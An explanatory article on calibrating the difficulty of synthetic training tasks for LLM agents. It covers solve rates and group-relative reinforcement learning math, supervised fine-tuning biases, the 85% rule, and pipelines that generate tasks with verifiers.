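# Difficulty calibration in synthetic training data for LLM agents

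## Agents, synthetic tasks and what difficulty means

Difficulty calibration, in language model training, means creating or choosing tasks whose difficulty suits the model being trained. It comes up mostly with LLM agents, which are large language models (LLMs) that work through a job over several steps with tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a database. Developers increasingly train agents on synthetic tasks, which are tasks written by a program or another model, because a program can generate hundreds of thousands of them. Many of these tasks teach the agent little because it solves them either every time or never.

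### Why agents train on synthetic tasks

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into a model and a harness. The harness, also called a scaffold, is ordinary code around the model. It assembles the prompt, runs the tool calls that the model writes, returns the results and repeats this until the task ends. An agent can open a customer's order and issue a refund, while a chatbot can only explain the shop's refund policy.

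Multi-step tool use is scarce in internet text, as Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. Few people publish a full record of, for example, what they typed into an order system and what came back. *Tmax* (2026) describes real data for command-line agents as often scarce or proprietary. People can write tasks to order, but the work is slow and easy to get wrong. Verma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *FABRIC* that an annotator has to understand each programming interface, fill in arguments of the right type and check what the tools return. The work is also expensive: Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task.

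Machine-written tasks cost far less than human-written ones. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had a model write command-line tasks inside real software environments for about $1.08 per accepted task, excluding the cost of testing the tasks on other models. Even the cheapest human-written task costs more than a hundred times as much, though this comparison somewhat overstates the savings because the human price also has to cover quality control. Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks across 64 invented apps. For agents that research questions in depth, *GRADS* (2026) calls synthetic generation the dominant approach.

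### What one training item contains

The August 2026 survey *What Makes Good Agentic Data?* represents each item of agent training data as four parts, (E, q, τ, v). E is the environment the agent acts in, including its databases, files and tools. The task, q, is usually an instruction in plain language. The trajectory, τ (tau), is the record of one attempt, and the verifier, v, decides whether that attempt succeeded. The survey treats the verifier as optional because some training data come without one.

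Suppose a customer has ordered the same office chair twice by mistake and asks the shop to cancel the later order and refund her. The customer is invented, but the shop follows the retail rules that Yao, Shinn and colleagues wrote for *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers. Its environment holds tables of customers, products and orders, which the agent can read and change only by calling a handful of tools. The agent also receives the shop's policy, which requires it to identify the customer by email or by name and zip code, cancel an order only while its status is "pending", get an explicit yes before changing anything, and refund to the original payment method.

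In a successful trajectory, the agent might look the customer up by email, list her orders, open the two that contain the chair, find both pending, and ask her to confirm the number of the later one and the reason for cancelling. Once she confirms, the agent calls the cancellation tool with the reason "ordered by mistake", the tool marks the order as cancelled and records the refund, and the agent tells her so. *JudgeMix* (2026) represents such a trajectory as the request followed by alternating actions and observations, (q, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), with each action depending on everything before it. An early mistake, such as opening the wrong order, can therefore make later actions wrong.

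The verifier compares the final database with a stored correct one, in which the later order is cancelled, a refund to the card she paid with is recorded, and every other row is unchanged. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. (Yao and colleagues also search the agent's messages for facts the customer asked for.) Many different conversations can end in the same database, so the agent can do the job in its own way. However, this check requires an instruction that allows only one correct outcome, which is why the customer has to specify the later order.

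Checking only the agent's reply would be easier, but it would miss some errors. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to take a payment of $15.50 and credit 155 loyalty points. All four required tool calls succeeded on the first turn, and the agent correctly told the customer about the 155 points. But it had gone through the checkout twice, leaving a balance of 310, so the attempt passed the check on the reply and failed the check on the database. Database checks also miss some errors. An agent that cancels the right order without asking first has broken the shop's rules but still ends with the right database, a weakness Yao and colleagues acknowledge in their own scoring. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that such checks overlook efficiency and the quality of the conversation.

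The survey assesses agent data by accuracy, complexity and diversity (ACE). Accuracy means that the four parts agree with one another and with what happens when the tools actually run. If the refund in the stored database goes to a card the customer never used, the item is worthless, whatever its other merits. Complexity is how hard the items are for a declared learner, meaning a particular model in a particular set-up. Diversity is how much the items cover and how little they repeat. Ten thousand duplicates of a chair task may all be accurate and suitably hard and still teach much the same thing. Accuracy determines which items can be used at all, while complexity and diversity determine how to divide a training budget among them. Difficulty calibration deals with complexity, which may not be the most important thing to improve, since Szot and colleagues found that new tools and databases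 help more than additional tasks as the budget grows.

### Two ways of training on an item

Supervised fine-tuning trains the learner (the model in training) on the trajectory of a successful attempt, which makes it likelier to produce the same reasoning and actions. The attempt often comes from a stronger model. Szot and colleagues used GLM-5.2, giving it up to four tries at each task. They kept the first try that the verifier passed and discarded the task if all four failed. They trained the learners only on the reasoning and actions, not on the tools' replies. Their filtering removes tasks that are too hard for GLM-5.2, but not tasks that the smaller learners could already do.

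In group-relative reinforcement learning, the learner attempts the same task several times, say eight, and the verifier scores each attempt. Training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Nobody has to supply an example solution, but the learner learns only from score differences within the group, so it learns nothing when all eight attempts score the same. This can happen even with partial credit. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a permit-issuing task whose faulty verifier awards 0.2 for a document that is already in place at the start. Eight attempts that do nothing would each score 0.2, and the learner would get no signal from them.

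Fine-tuning is therefore less demanding than reinforcement learning. It needs only one good trajectory, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees observed, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different outcomes.

### Hard for which model?

Huang and colleagues ran six models on the same 105 command-line tasks in the same harness. Pass rates ranged from 17% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 47% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Tools also make a difference. *Anchor* (2026) gave the same business-software tasks to agents that write code and agents that operate a web browser. With five tries at each task, the coding agents solved 70.5% of the easy ones at least once, and the browser agents solved 46.5%. Changing the harness can alter which tasks a system solves without uniformly improving its performance, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026).

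A task's difficulty depends on which model attempts it and with which tools. Its realized difficulty is measured by the solve rate, the share of that model's attempts at the task that succeed. Its intended difficulty is the level that the generator, the program or model that writes the tasks, was meant to produce. A generator meant to produce hard tasks might require more steps, add conditions to the request, or simply label the tasks "hard".

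The intended difficulty of a synthetic task can differ widely from its measured difficulty. Huang and colleagues compared the difficulty labels of three synthetic task sets with published pass rates and found rank correlations of only −0.07 to −0.11, where −1 would mean that a harder label always went with a lower pass rate. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used command-line test, the ratings people gave the tasks they wrote reached −0.46. Synthetic labels can also match results, as in *Anchor*, where coding agents scored 70.5% on easy tasks and 22.3% on hard ones. This may be because its generator sets difficulty through countable features, such as the number of manufacturing orders and constraints in a planning problem. Checking an intended difficulty still requires having a model attempt the tasks.

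### The duplicate order, three times over

Suppose a learner tries three versions of the duplicate-order task eight times each, with these (invented) results.

| What the customer wants | What the agent has to work out | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the later of two identical chair orders; she gives its number | Nothing beyond checking the order and getting a yes | 8 of 8 |
| The same, but she gives no number, and the newest pending order is for the same chair in a different fabric, which she means to keep | Which two orders match exactly, beyond the product name | 4 of 8 |
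| She bought furniture for a whole office in one large order, then bought it all again in pieces; keep the large order and cancel the pieces | Which of forty pending orders add up to the large one, when no two look alike | 0 of 8 |

When the learner is given the order number, it succeeds every time, so group-relative training has no differences between attempts to learn from. Fine-tuning could still use a trajectory from this version of the task, but it would mostly train the learner to do what it already does.

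Where the number is missing, four attempts cancel the true duplicate and four cancel the chair she wanted. Suppose the successful attempts opened the item details and the others relied on the product's name. Training can then reinforce opening the details, which the learner already does half the time. This is a mixed-outcome task, meaning that some of the learner's attempts succeed and others fail. Some researchers liken such tasks to the zone of proximal development, a term from educational theory for what a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help.

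The office furniture task gives group-relative training nothing to learn from either, although a stronger model might solve it and provide a trajectory for fine-tuning. A score of 0 of 8 can also mean that the task is broken. If the generator had put the refund on the wrong card in the database it stored as correct, every competent attempt would fail and the score would be the same. Broken tasks are common enough to matter. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) audited 125 tasks that no model had passed legitimately and kept only 78 as candidates for being truly unsolved. While building *τ-bench*, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and rechecked every one with a zero or low success rate.

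These scores can change as the learner trains. After training on the missing-number version, it may soon solve that version 8 times out of 8, and it may start to solve the office order.

Generators do not reliably produce tasks that a learner solves on some attempts and fails on others. *Tmax* describes existing methods for command-line tasks as often producing pools that current models either solve trivially or cannot solve at all. Such tasks waste computing in training as well as the effort of writing them. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the company Mechanize of around $2,400 in computing per task for reinforcement learning. *Tmax* skips the compute-intensive step of having a strong model check each task beforehand, and lets the training process pass over tasks on which all attempts score alike, but the learner still has to make those attempts first. It remains to find out how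 to get more tasks that a given learner solves some of the time, and whether that learner then reaches the same ability with less data, once the resources spent finding those tasks are counted.

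## Why tasks that are too easy or too hard teach little

In the duplicate-order example, the learner gained nothing from group-relative training on a task it solved in all eight attempts or in none. We can calculate from a task's solve rate how often this happens and how much a group with both successes and failures teaches. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't compare attempts within a group, so easy and hard tasks teach little there for different reasons.

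### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

Suppose the learner attempts a task K times and the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. If m attempts succeed, the group's average reward is m/K. Training then scores each attempt by its advantage, which in the simplest case is its reward minus the group's average.

With four successes in eight attempts, the average is 0.5, so each success scores +0.5 and each failure −0.5. With eight successes the average is 1, and with none it is 0. Either way, every attempt matches the average and scores 0, so the task adds nothing to the update.

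Now let p be the solve rate, and suppose the attempts are independent. All K succeed with probability p^K and all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, which leaves

P(mixed group) = 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

The probability that a group of K = 8 attempts is mixed, with both successes and failures, is 0.99 when the learner solves the task half the time, 0.57 at a solve rate of 10%, 0.34 at 5% and 0.08 at 1%. At 1%, about twelve in thirteen groups are wasted. The probability is the same for solve rates p and 1 − p, so a task that the learner solves 95% of the time also gives a mixed group only a third of the time.

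Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with measured solve rates. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be unanimous, and the share in groups drawn from the recorded attempts was within two percentage points of that. The share depends on the task set's solve rates and can be much higher. In *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025), a model trained only on the hardest problems got almost no reward for most of the run.

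### Why the signal peaks at one half

The chance of a mixed group barely separates a task with a 30% solve rate (0.94) from one with a 50% solve rate (0.99). The split inside the group also matters, and variance captures it. Variance is the average squared distance of a reward from its mean. A success, with probability p, lies 1 − p above the mean, and a failure, with probability 1 − p, lies p below it. The variance is therefore

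p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)².

The last form peaks at p = ½ because any distance from ½, in either direction, subtracts from ¼. The chance that one of two randomly chosen attempts succeeds and the other fails is 2p(1 − p), and group-relative training uses such contrasts. A group of eight attempts contains 16 pairs of a success and a failure if four succeed, seven if one succeeds, and none if all succeed or all fail.

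The update itself has the same shape. For each attempt there is a direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the attempt becomes more likely. Adding these up, each weighted by its advantage, gives

update = (m/K)(1 − m/K) × (average direction of successes − average direction of failures).

The term in brackets determines what the learner learns. In the version of the duplicate-order task where the customer gives no order number, all eight attempts look her up and list her orders, so those steps roughly cancel. This leaves opening the item details, which only the successful attempts do. The multiplier in front of the brackets is the variance of the group's rewards, which is 0.25 when four of the eight attempts succeed and 0.11 when only one does.

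*Staying in the Sweet Spot* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on how much one training step can reduce the learner's loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The bound is proportional to p(1 − p), so it too peaks at a 50% pass rate. Because it is only an upper bound, a task with a 50% pass rate can still teach nothing useful. Suppose the generator omits which of two identical chair orders the customer wants to cancel, and its stored answer cancels the later one. A learner that picks at random passes half the time, so the variance is at its maximum. But the learner can learn only the habit of choosing the later order, which will be wrong on tasks where the stored answer is the earlier one.

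### Dividing by the standard deviation

After subtracting the average, GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which is √(m(K − m))/K for m successes in K attempts. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the resulting scores as √((K − m)/m) for a success and −√(m/(K − m)) for a failure. For one success in eight attempts, the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.331. The success scores 0.875/0.331, or about 2.65, and each of the seven failures scores about −0.38.

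| Successes in 8 | Score of a success and a failure, undivided | Score of a success and a failure, divided | Size of update, undivided | Size of update, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, 0 | none, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.88, −0.13 | +2.65, −0.38 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +0.50, −0.50 | +1.00, −1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.13, −0.88 | +0.38, −2.65 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0, none | 0, none | 0 | 0 |

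(Software that uses the sample standard deviation, with K − 1 in place of K, gives 2.47 for the lone success instead of 2.65.)

The last two columns show only the multiplier in front of the bracket. Bay and Yearick proved that the division changes this multiplier from the group's variance to exactly its standard deviation. Taking the square root narrows the relative gap between small and large values, so a group with one success gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group, up from 44%. The added weight is a risk because a lone success may be a fluke.

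Dividing by the standard deviation cannot help a group with no successes, because the numerator is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) At a solve rate of 5%, all eight attempts have the same outcome in about two-thirds of groups. Averaged over all groups of eight, the multiplier at 5% is about a quarter of its value at 50% with the division and about a fifth without it.

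Even when an attempt at a very hard task succeeds, the success gets less weight than its rarity warrants. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for solve rates below 1/K, where K is the number of attempts in a group. If a task's true solve rate is 1%, a success scored against that rate would get 0.99 divided by the true standard deviation of 0.0995, or about 10. But training estimates the rate from only eight attempts, and a group containing a success has an average of at least one in eight, so the success scores at most 2.65. Similarly, a rare failure on a nearly mastered task gets too small a penalty. The bias arises because only groups containing both successes and failures contribute to learning. Over all groups, the advantages before division by the standard deviation are right on average.

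It is unclear how much the division matters in practice. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 tasks, each with one adjustable number in place of a language model, and found that the hardest tasks improved with the division and stayed stuck without it. But *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about a billion parameters on grade-school maths with four variants of the normalization, and final accuracy ranged only from 49.7% to 53.7%. Two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. The runs lasted only 80 steps, so they could have missed a slow effect on hard tasks.

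### Supervised fine-tuning wastes tasks for other reasons

Fine-tuning raises the probability that the learner assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in an example trajectory. *AgentFrontier* (Chen, Qiao et al., 2025) fine-tuned agents for web research by minimizing the sum of −log(probability) over the tokens the agent writes.

With this objective, the gradient on the correct token's logit has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model already assigns to that token. The magnitude is 0.9 for a token at 10% and 0.01 for a token at 99%. Fine-tuning therefore gains little from the version in which the customer gives the order number, because the model already assigns high probability to the correct tokens.

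Fine-tuning on a task may still teach a learner something even if it already solves the task every time. For example, the learner might open all of a customer's orders in turn, while a stronger model's trajectory goes straight to the right two. Fine-tuning on that trajectory could teach the shorter route, even though the solve rate cannot rise. To judge whether a task is too easy for fine-tuning, it is therefore more useful to measure how likely the learner already is to produce the trajectory, which the solve rate only approximates.

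Hard tasks cause problems before training starts, because a model first has to produce the trajectory. Chen and colleagues gave each difficult question to a stronger agent three times, kept it if at least one answer was right, and set it aside for human experts if all three were wrong. A question that the stronger agent solves 90% of the time almost always passes this filter, while one that it solves 10% of the time passes with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The questions that pass are therefore easier for the stronger agent, on average, than the ones the generator wrote.

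Training data skews more toward easy tasks when the trajectories come from the learner's own successes. With eight attempts at each task, a task with a 90% solve rate yields 7.2 passing trajectories on average and a task with a 5% solve rate yields 0.4, so the easy task appears 18 times as often. Capping the number of trajectories per task would reduce the imbalance, but it would not add examples of tasks the learner never solved.

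Stored answers can cause a similar bias in reinforcement learning. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had a strong model write the answers to synthetic maths problems, and kept only the problems on which at least half of its answers agreed. This removes many broken problems, but also sound ones that the strong model answers inconsistently.

Passing trajectories on hard tasks are also less trustworthy. In the missing-number version, with three pending orders for a chair of the same name, suppose the stronger model never opens the item details and cancels one of the three at random. It is right a third of the time, so four tries produce at least one passing trajectory 80% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁴). The database check accepts a lucky guess just as it accepts a careful comparison, and fine-tuning on the guess teaches the learner to guess. On an easy task most successes come from a sound method,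 but as a task gets harder, sound successes become rare while lucky ones may not, so luck accounts for a larger share of the passing trajectories.

Another reason some researchers give for avoiding hard examples is that they overwhelm the learner. *Learning with Challenges* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this premise to generate training data for agents that operate phone apps. It argues, by analogy with how people acquire skills, that clicking an obvious button teaches little and that navigating several nested menus may be too hard. Evidence from fine-tuning gives less support for avoiding hard examples than for avoiding easy ones. *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning* (2025) split its data into easy, medium and hard thirds and concluded that the harder data mattered more, though no third beat the full set.

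### What Montessori-Instruct measured

*Montessori-Instruct* (Li, Yu and Xiong, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) comes closer to a direct measurement because it estimates how much each synthetic example helps a particular learner. It might seem to be the natural source for the claim that tasks that are too easy or too hard teach little.

They first had a "teacher" model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, write about 10,000 instructions with responses. For each pair, they trained the learner for a single step on that pair alone and measured its loss on a separate reference set, counting the example as helpful if the loss fell and harmful if it rose. They then matched helpful and harmful instructions that came from the same prompt, 6,792 entries in all. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, to make the teacher prefer the helpful kind. Finally, the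 retrained teacher wrote 10,000 new examples, and the learner trained on those from scratch.

After two rounds, an 8-billion-parameter learner beat one trained on the unmodified teacher's examples in 56.8% of length-adjusted comparisons on Alpaca Eval, a test of instruction following. A learner trained on data from the stronger GPT-4o won 55.0%. Training the teacher on the learner's response to data therefore modestly improved the results.

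The study's results fit the claim that easy examples teach little. The harmful examples it lists include a request to explain artificial intelligence in 100 words and a one-sentence translation into Spanish, and the retrained teacher wrote longer and more complex instructions. However, the experiments did not vary difficulty or test examples that are too hard, so they do not show that both extremes fail. They also used only single-turn instructions without tools or a verifier.

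The closest test of difficulty is a side experiment in which the researchers replaced influence with the learner's training loss on each example, which roughly measures how unexpected the example is. Using loss reached 52.3%, compared with 54.9% for influence after one round and 50% for the plain baseline. High loss was a worse guide to usefulness than influence, but it still beat the baseline, so this is weak evidence against hard examples.

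In the same study, a teacher tuned to a model of 1.1 billion parameters produced data that improved four other learners of 7 to 9 billion parameters. This complicates the idea that data must suit one learner, because some of what made the examples useful was evidently not specific to the learner whose responses shaped them.

### The 85% rule

A different setting has a precise optimum other than one half. *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that sorts stimuli into two categories, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Each stimulus has a strength Δ (here, how many of the dots move together), and the learner perceives Δ plus random noise. It answers wrongly when the noise pushes the perceived value to the wrong side of zero. Skill, β, is the inverse of the noise's typical size, so accuracy depends on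 the product βΔ.

Training adjusts the learner's parameters by gradient descent on its error rate. The rate of learning therefore depends on how much accuracy would rise for a small gain in skill, which is

Δ × f(βΔ),

where f is the height of the noise's distribution at that point. When Δ is large, f is close to zero, because the learner already gets nearly everything right. When Δ is close to zero, the whole product is close to zero, because a sharper eye is no help with dots that have no direction. For noise that follows the bell curve the product peaks at βΔ = 1, where the learner is right 84.13% of the time.

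The factor Δ moves the peak away from 50% accuracy. Without it, only f(βΔ) would remain, which peaks at Δ = 0, where accuracy is 50%. In this model, skill multiplies the signal in the stimulus, and a two-way choice that the learner gets right half the time has no signal to multiply. Agent tasks are usually different. Random actions almost never leave the database in the right state, so a 50% solve rate means that the learner has a method that works about half the time. The exception is an ambiguous request to cancel one of two identical orders, where the learner can only guess and a high-variance score is just noise.

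The use of rewards does not explain the difference. Wilson and colleagues also simulated a model of how monkeys learn the dots task, which updates on rewards of 1 or 0, and it learned best near 85% accuracy too.

Other assumptions matter more. The rule assumes two categories, stimuli that arrive one at a time, and learning that changes only the size of the noise. The optimal training accuracy falls to 82% and 75% under two other noise distributions that produce more extreme values. The researchers expected a different result for more than two categories, and suggested that fast learning in batches might call for some harder examples. They also noted that a learner which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule with perfect memory learns the same from a set of examples in any order, so timing examples by difficulty doesn't help it. In their test on images of handwritten digits, final accuracy was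 highest when training accuracy was at or near 85%, and about ten points lower at the worst training accuracy.

The 85% rule gives little reason to make agent tasks that a learner solves 85% of the time. In group-relative training, such a task has a reward variance of 0.13, about half the maximum, and in 27% of groups of eight attempts, every attempt is correct.

### Where the argument weakens

The results so far for group-relative training assume a reward of 0 or 1. With partial credit, attempts can earn different rewards even when none fully succeeds. In the office furniture version, the verifier could give credit for each duplicate piece correctly cancelled, so an attempt that cancels twelve of the twenty would score higher than one that cancels five. For this reason, *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on training an office-work agent, recommends partial credit over pass-or-fail scoring.

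Dividing by the standard deviation can undo the benefit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that if seven attempts score the same and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth gets the same advantage as a lone full success among seven failures, however small the difference. An attempt that cancels twelve pieces when the other seven each cancel eleven would therefore be reinforced as strongly as that lone success, even if the extra piece was luck. Without the division, small differences in score produce small advantages. Yang and colleagues also show that the bias in mixed groups persists when rewards are fractions.

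Larger groups of attempts make some hard tasks useful. At a 5% solve rate, 64 attempts include both successes and failures 96% of the time, up from 34% with eight. But at a 1% solve rate, 64 attempts give such a mixed group less than half the time, and reaching 95% would take about 300. Bay and Yearick calculated that the average update comes within 5% of what an unlimited group would give at 11 attempts for a task with a 50% solve rate and 69 for one at 5%. For an agent, where one attempt can involve dozens of tool calls, those extra attempts would often be better used on other tasks. Some tasks may be too hard for any practical group size. *SPEED-RL* (2025) had two maths models attempt 1,000 problems 50 times each. One never solved 34% of them, and the other never solved 25.8%. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem would fail 50 times in a row only 8% of the time, so most of these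 problems probably had even lower solve rates.

More attempts also help on easy tasks, because they make a rare failure more likely to turn up. Adding artificial failures takes less compute. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds artificial attempts with a reward of zero to an all-correct group, which gives every real attempt a positive advantage. Adding more zeros increases that advantage, but the paper reports that this does not improve performance. This is as expected from the earlier formula, since the artificial failures contain no actual mistake for the learner to move away from.

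Hints change a task's solve rate. Li, Sun and colleagues give the learner the opening of a worked solution and let it finish. They sample attempts in several rounds, fit a curve relating hint length to accuracy for each problem, and choose the next hint so that the learner should succeed about half the time. A problem the learner cannot solve unaided can then produce groups of attempts with both successes and failures. However, the learner practises the hinted problem and may never learn to write the opening itself, so they add a fine-tuning term that trains it to reproduce the hint. The method takes its hints from a full solution, so it does not work for a task that nobody has solved.

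Another way to avoid the problem is to use feedback that does not depend on success. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model supplies its own token-by-token probabilities for whatever the learner writes, right or wrong. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) applied this method to grade-school problems and to very hard ones, and the gains were within two points of each other, though a varied mix generally did better than either. How much extreme difficulty hurts learning therefore depends on the training method, and the harm is greatest when the method needs a successful attempt to copy or compare.

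These calculations describe a single update, but solve rates change as the learner trains. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) held out 200 tasks that a small agent had failed even with a teacher's corrections. After fine-tuning on other tasks, the agent solved 17.3% of the held-out maths tasks and 20.4% of the held-out search tasks, and reinforcement learning raised these rates to 24.3% and 26.3%. At a 20% solve rate, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 83% of the time, so tasks that would have wasted nearly every attempt at the start had become good training material without being altered.

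*Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) reselects its fine-tuning examples as the learner improves. In its maths data, one example that suited the learner at first was soon dropped because the learner had mastered it, and another that had been too hard was added later. A task that scores zero out of eight is therefore worth setting aside and trying again later, provided someone has checked that it is not broken.

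## Generating tasks whose solutions can be checked

Difficulty is only meaningful if a generator produces tasks that have a correct answer and a verifier that can check for it. Generators do this in one of two orders. Task-first pipelines write a task and then look for a solution and a test, while solution-first pipelines build a valid path or a correct final state and then write a task that leads to it.

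### Writing the task first

Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, generated 3,255 command-line tasks without human writers. A language model first writes each task from a prompt that combines a randomly chosen category (such as log analysis or database queries), a level of complexity and a scenario (such as a data analyst processing spreadsheets). It returns a request that someone might make of an AI assistant, along with a note, hidden from the agent, that gives the exact file contents, paths and expected results.

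The model then writes instructions for building a container, which is an isolated computing environment with the files and software the task needs. It also writes tests that check the starting state, for example that a log file exists. If the container fails these tests, the model receives the error and tries again, for up to three rounds. If the container still fails, the pipeline abandons the task.

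The final tests come next. They compare the state after an attempt with the private note, for example by checking that the agent has created a summary file with the right counts. The pipeline runs them once on the untouched container, where they must fail, because otherwise an agent could pass by doing nothing.

In the last step, OpenAI's o3 model attempts each task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps only the tasks that o3 solves at least once, about half of the candidates. o3 solved roughly half of the remaining tasks on all 16 attempts, so a learner as strong as o3 would gain nothing from group-relative training on them.

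Gandhi and colleagues trained much weaker models, using reinforcement learning that rewarded an attempt only if it passed the final tests. The verifiers were evidently good enough to learn from, since Qwen2.5-7B's solve rate on held-out tasks from the same pipeline rose from 10.7% to 53.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of human-written tasks, its solve rate rose only from 2.2% to 3.4%. Gandhi and colleagues note that their tasks resemble competitive programming problems more than the vague requests people actually make.

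### Starting from the solution

*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) reverses the order by having a model write a blueprint first. The blueprint specifies the records and rules that lead to the answer, what the environment must contain and what the verifier will check. The pipeline then writes the user's question and builds the environment to match.

One blueprint concerns a purchasing manager for metal parts who wants to know whether suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region deliver on time. The agent has to filter a delivery log by region, product category and quarter, calculate the on-time rate, and compare it with the required rate in a table of policies. The pipeline fills an 800-row log and a 200-row policy table with data that support this path, and adds distractors, such as a policy that sets an 85% threshold for a different measure. The agent sees 50 log rows at a time, but 96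 are relevant, so it gets the wrong rate if it reads only the first page. The manager asks whether the vendors are "actually hitting the mark this quarter", without specifying the filters or the threshold.

The pipeline computes the stored answer by running the blueprint's steps on the finished tables, rather than using a number the model proposed. In this example, 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time, below the required 90%. The pipeline also checks for distractors that change the result and for other equally defensible answers. When it finds a fault, it repairs and rebuilds the part responsible. It does not repair a valid task just because an agent fails it, so hard tasks stay in the set.

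The pipeline draws a set of generation parameters before writing a blueprint. Noronha and colleagues compared a low and a high setting in an office environment with seven tools.

| Parameter | What it controls | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology | The shape of the reasoning | 50% look up one record, 20% combine several findings | 10% look up one record, 50% combine several findings |
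| Capability axes | The skills needed, such as arithmetic, date reasoning or finding an unstated rule | Same in both | Same in both |
| Interaction depth | The maximum number of tool calls | 15 | 15 |
| Obfuscation | How much the question leaves out, from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Distractors | The number of misleading records or access restrictions | 3 to 5 | 3 to 10 |

Over eight attempts per task, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged a score below 0.3 on 39% of the tasks from the high setting and on 10% of those from the low setting. The parameters therefore change how hard a set of tasks is overall, but they predict the difficulty of any single task much less reliably, since Opus averaged 0.8 or more on 51% of the tasks from the high setting.

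In *Learn-by-interact*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2025) rewrite instructions to match what an agent actually did, a method they call backward construction. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write instructions from software documentation and then try to carry them out, but many attempts did something else. One instruction was to load a file from Google Drive into BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, but the agent chose Google Cloud Storage as the source. A model then rewrote the instruction to request a file from Cloud Storage, which turned the failed attempt into a correct example.

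Instructions can also be written for parts of an attempt. An attempt with 13 actions contains 91 sequences of one or more consecutive actions, and each can have its own instruction. For web tasks, 10,734 attempts yielded 185,635 examples. Two models then judged whether each example was coherent and matched its instruction, and 109,276 satisfied both.

Training on these examples raised the WebArena score of Codestral-22B, an open model, from 4.7% to 27.8%. WebArena is a test of web agents. In an earlier version of the study with about a tenth as many examples, Su and colleagues reported 24.2% with backward construction and 10.2% without it. Backward construction also produces more examples from the same attempts, which may explain some of that difference.

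Backward construction produces trajectories but no program to score new attempts, so it suits fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning. It also offers little control over difficulty, because the tasks are whatever the agent happened to do, and some consist of a single click. TaskCraft and AgentSynth, which assemble long tasks from short ones, also build on steps with known results but target difficulty more directly.

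### Writing and debugging the verifier

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) gives agents copies of real websites to practise on. A coding agent rebuilds each site from screenshots, including its database, and writes a software interface that lets programs read the site's data directly. The coding agent then explores the copy in an automated browser, writes up the bugs it finds, fixes them and tests again. Building a site and its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average.

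A language model writes each task together with a short validation program. For example, one task is to sort the apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the first listing's name and minimum monthly price. The validation program runs the same search through the software interface. If the search fails, the task is invalid. Otherwise, the result is stored as the answer, and the verifier checks that the agent's reply includes that name and price.

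Four graduate students checked a sample of 30 tasks and judged 90% of the tasks doable and 76% of the verifiers correct. Most verifier errors occurred because resetting the site between attempts did not preserve the random seed, the number that makes randomly generated data come out the same each time. The site could then come back with different listings and prices, leaving the stored answer out of date. Running the validation program again reveals the mismatch and supplies a new answer.

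*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) uses both orders across 1,978 environments. Its solution-first method links the tools in an environment, giving more weight to links where one tool needs another's output. A random walk along the links picks a sequence of tools. The pipeline runs the sequence, and a model writes a task that matches the results.

The task-first method handles jobs with loops and conditions. A model writes the task and then a Python script that solves it, revising the script until it runs without errors. The script's output becomes the stored answer. The model then writes and debugs a second script, which checks an attempt's answer and the state of the database. Finally, an agent attempts the task five times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least two attempts succeed.

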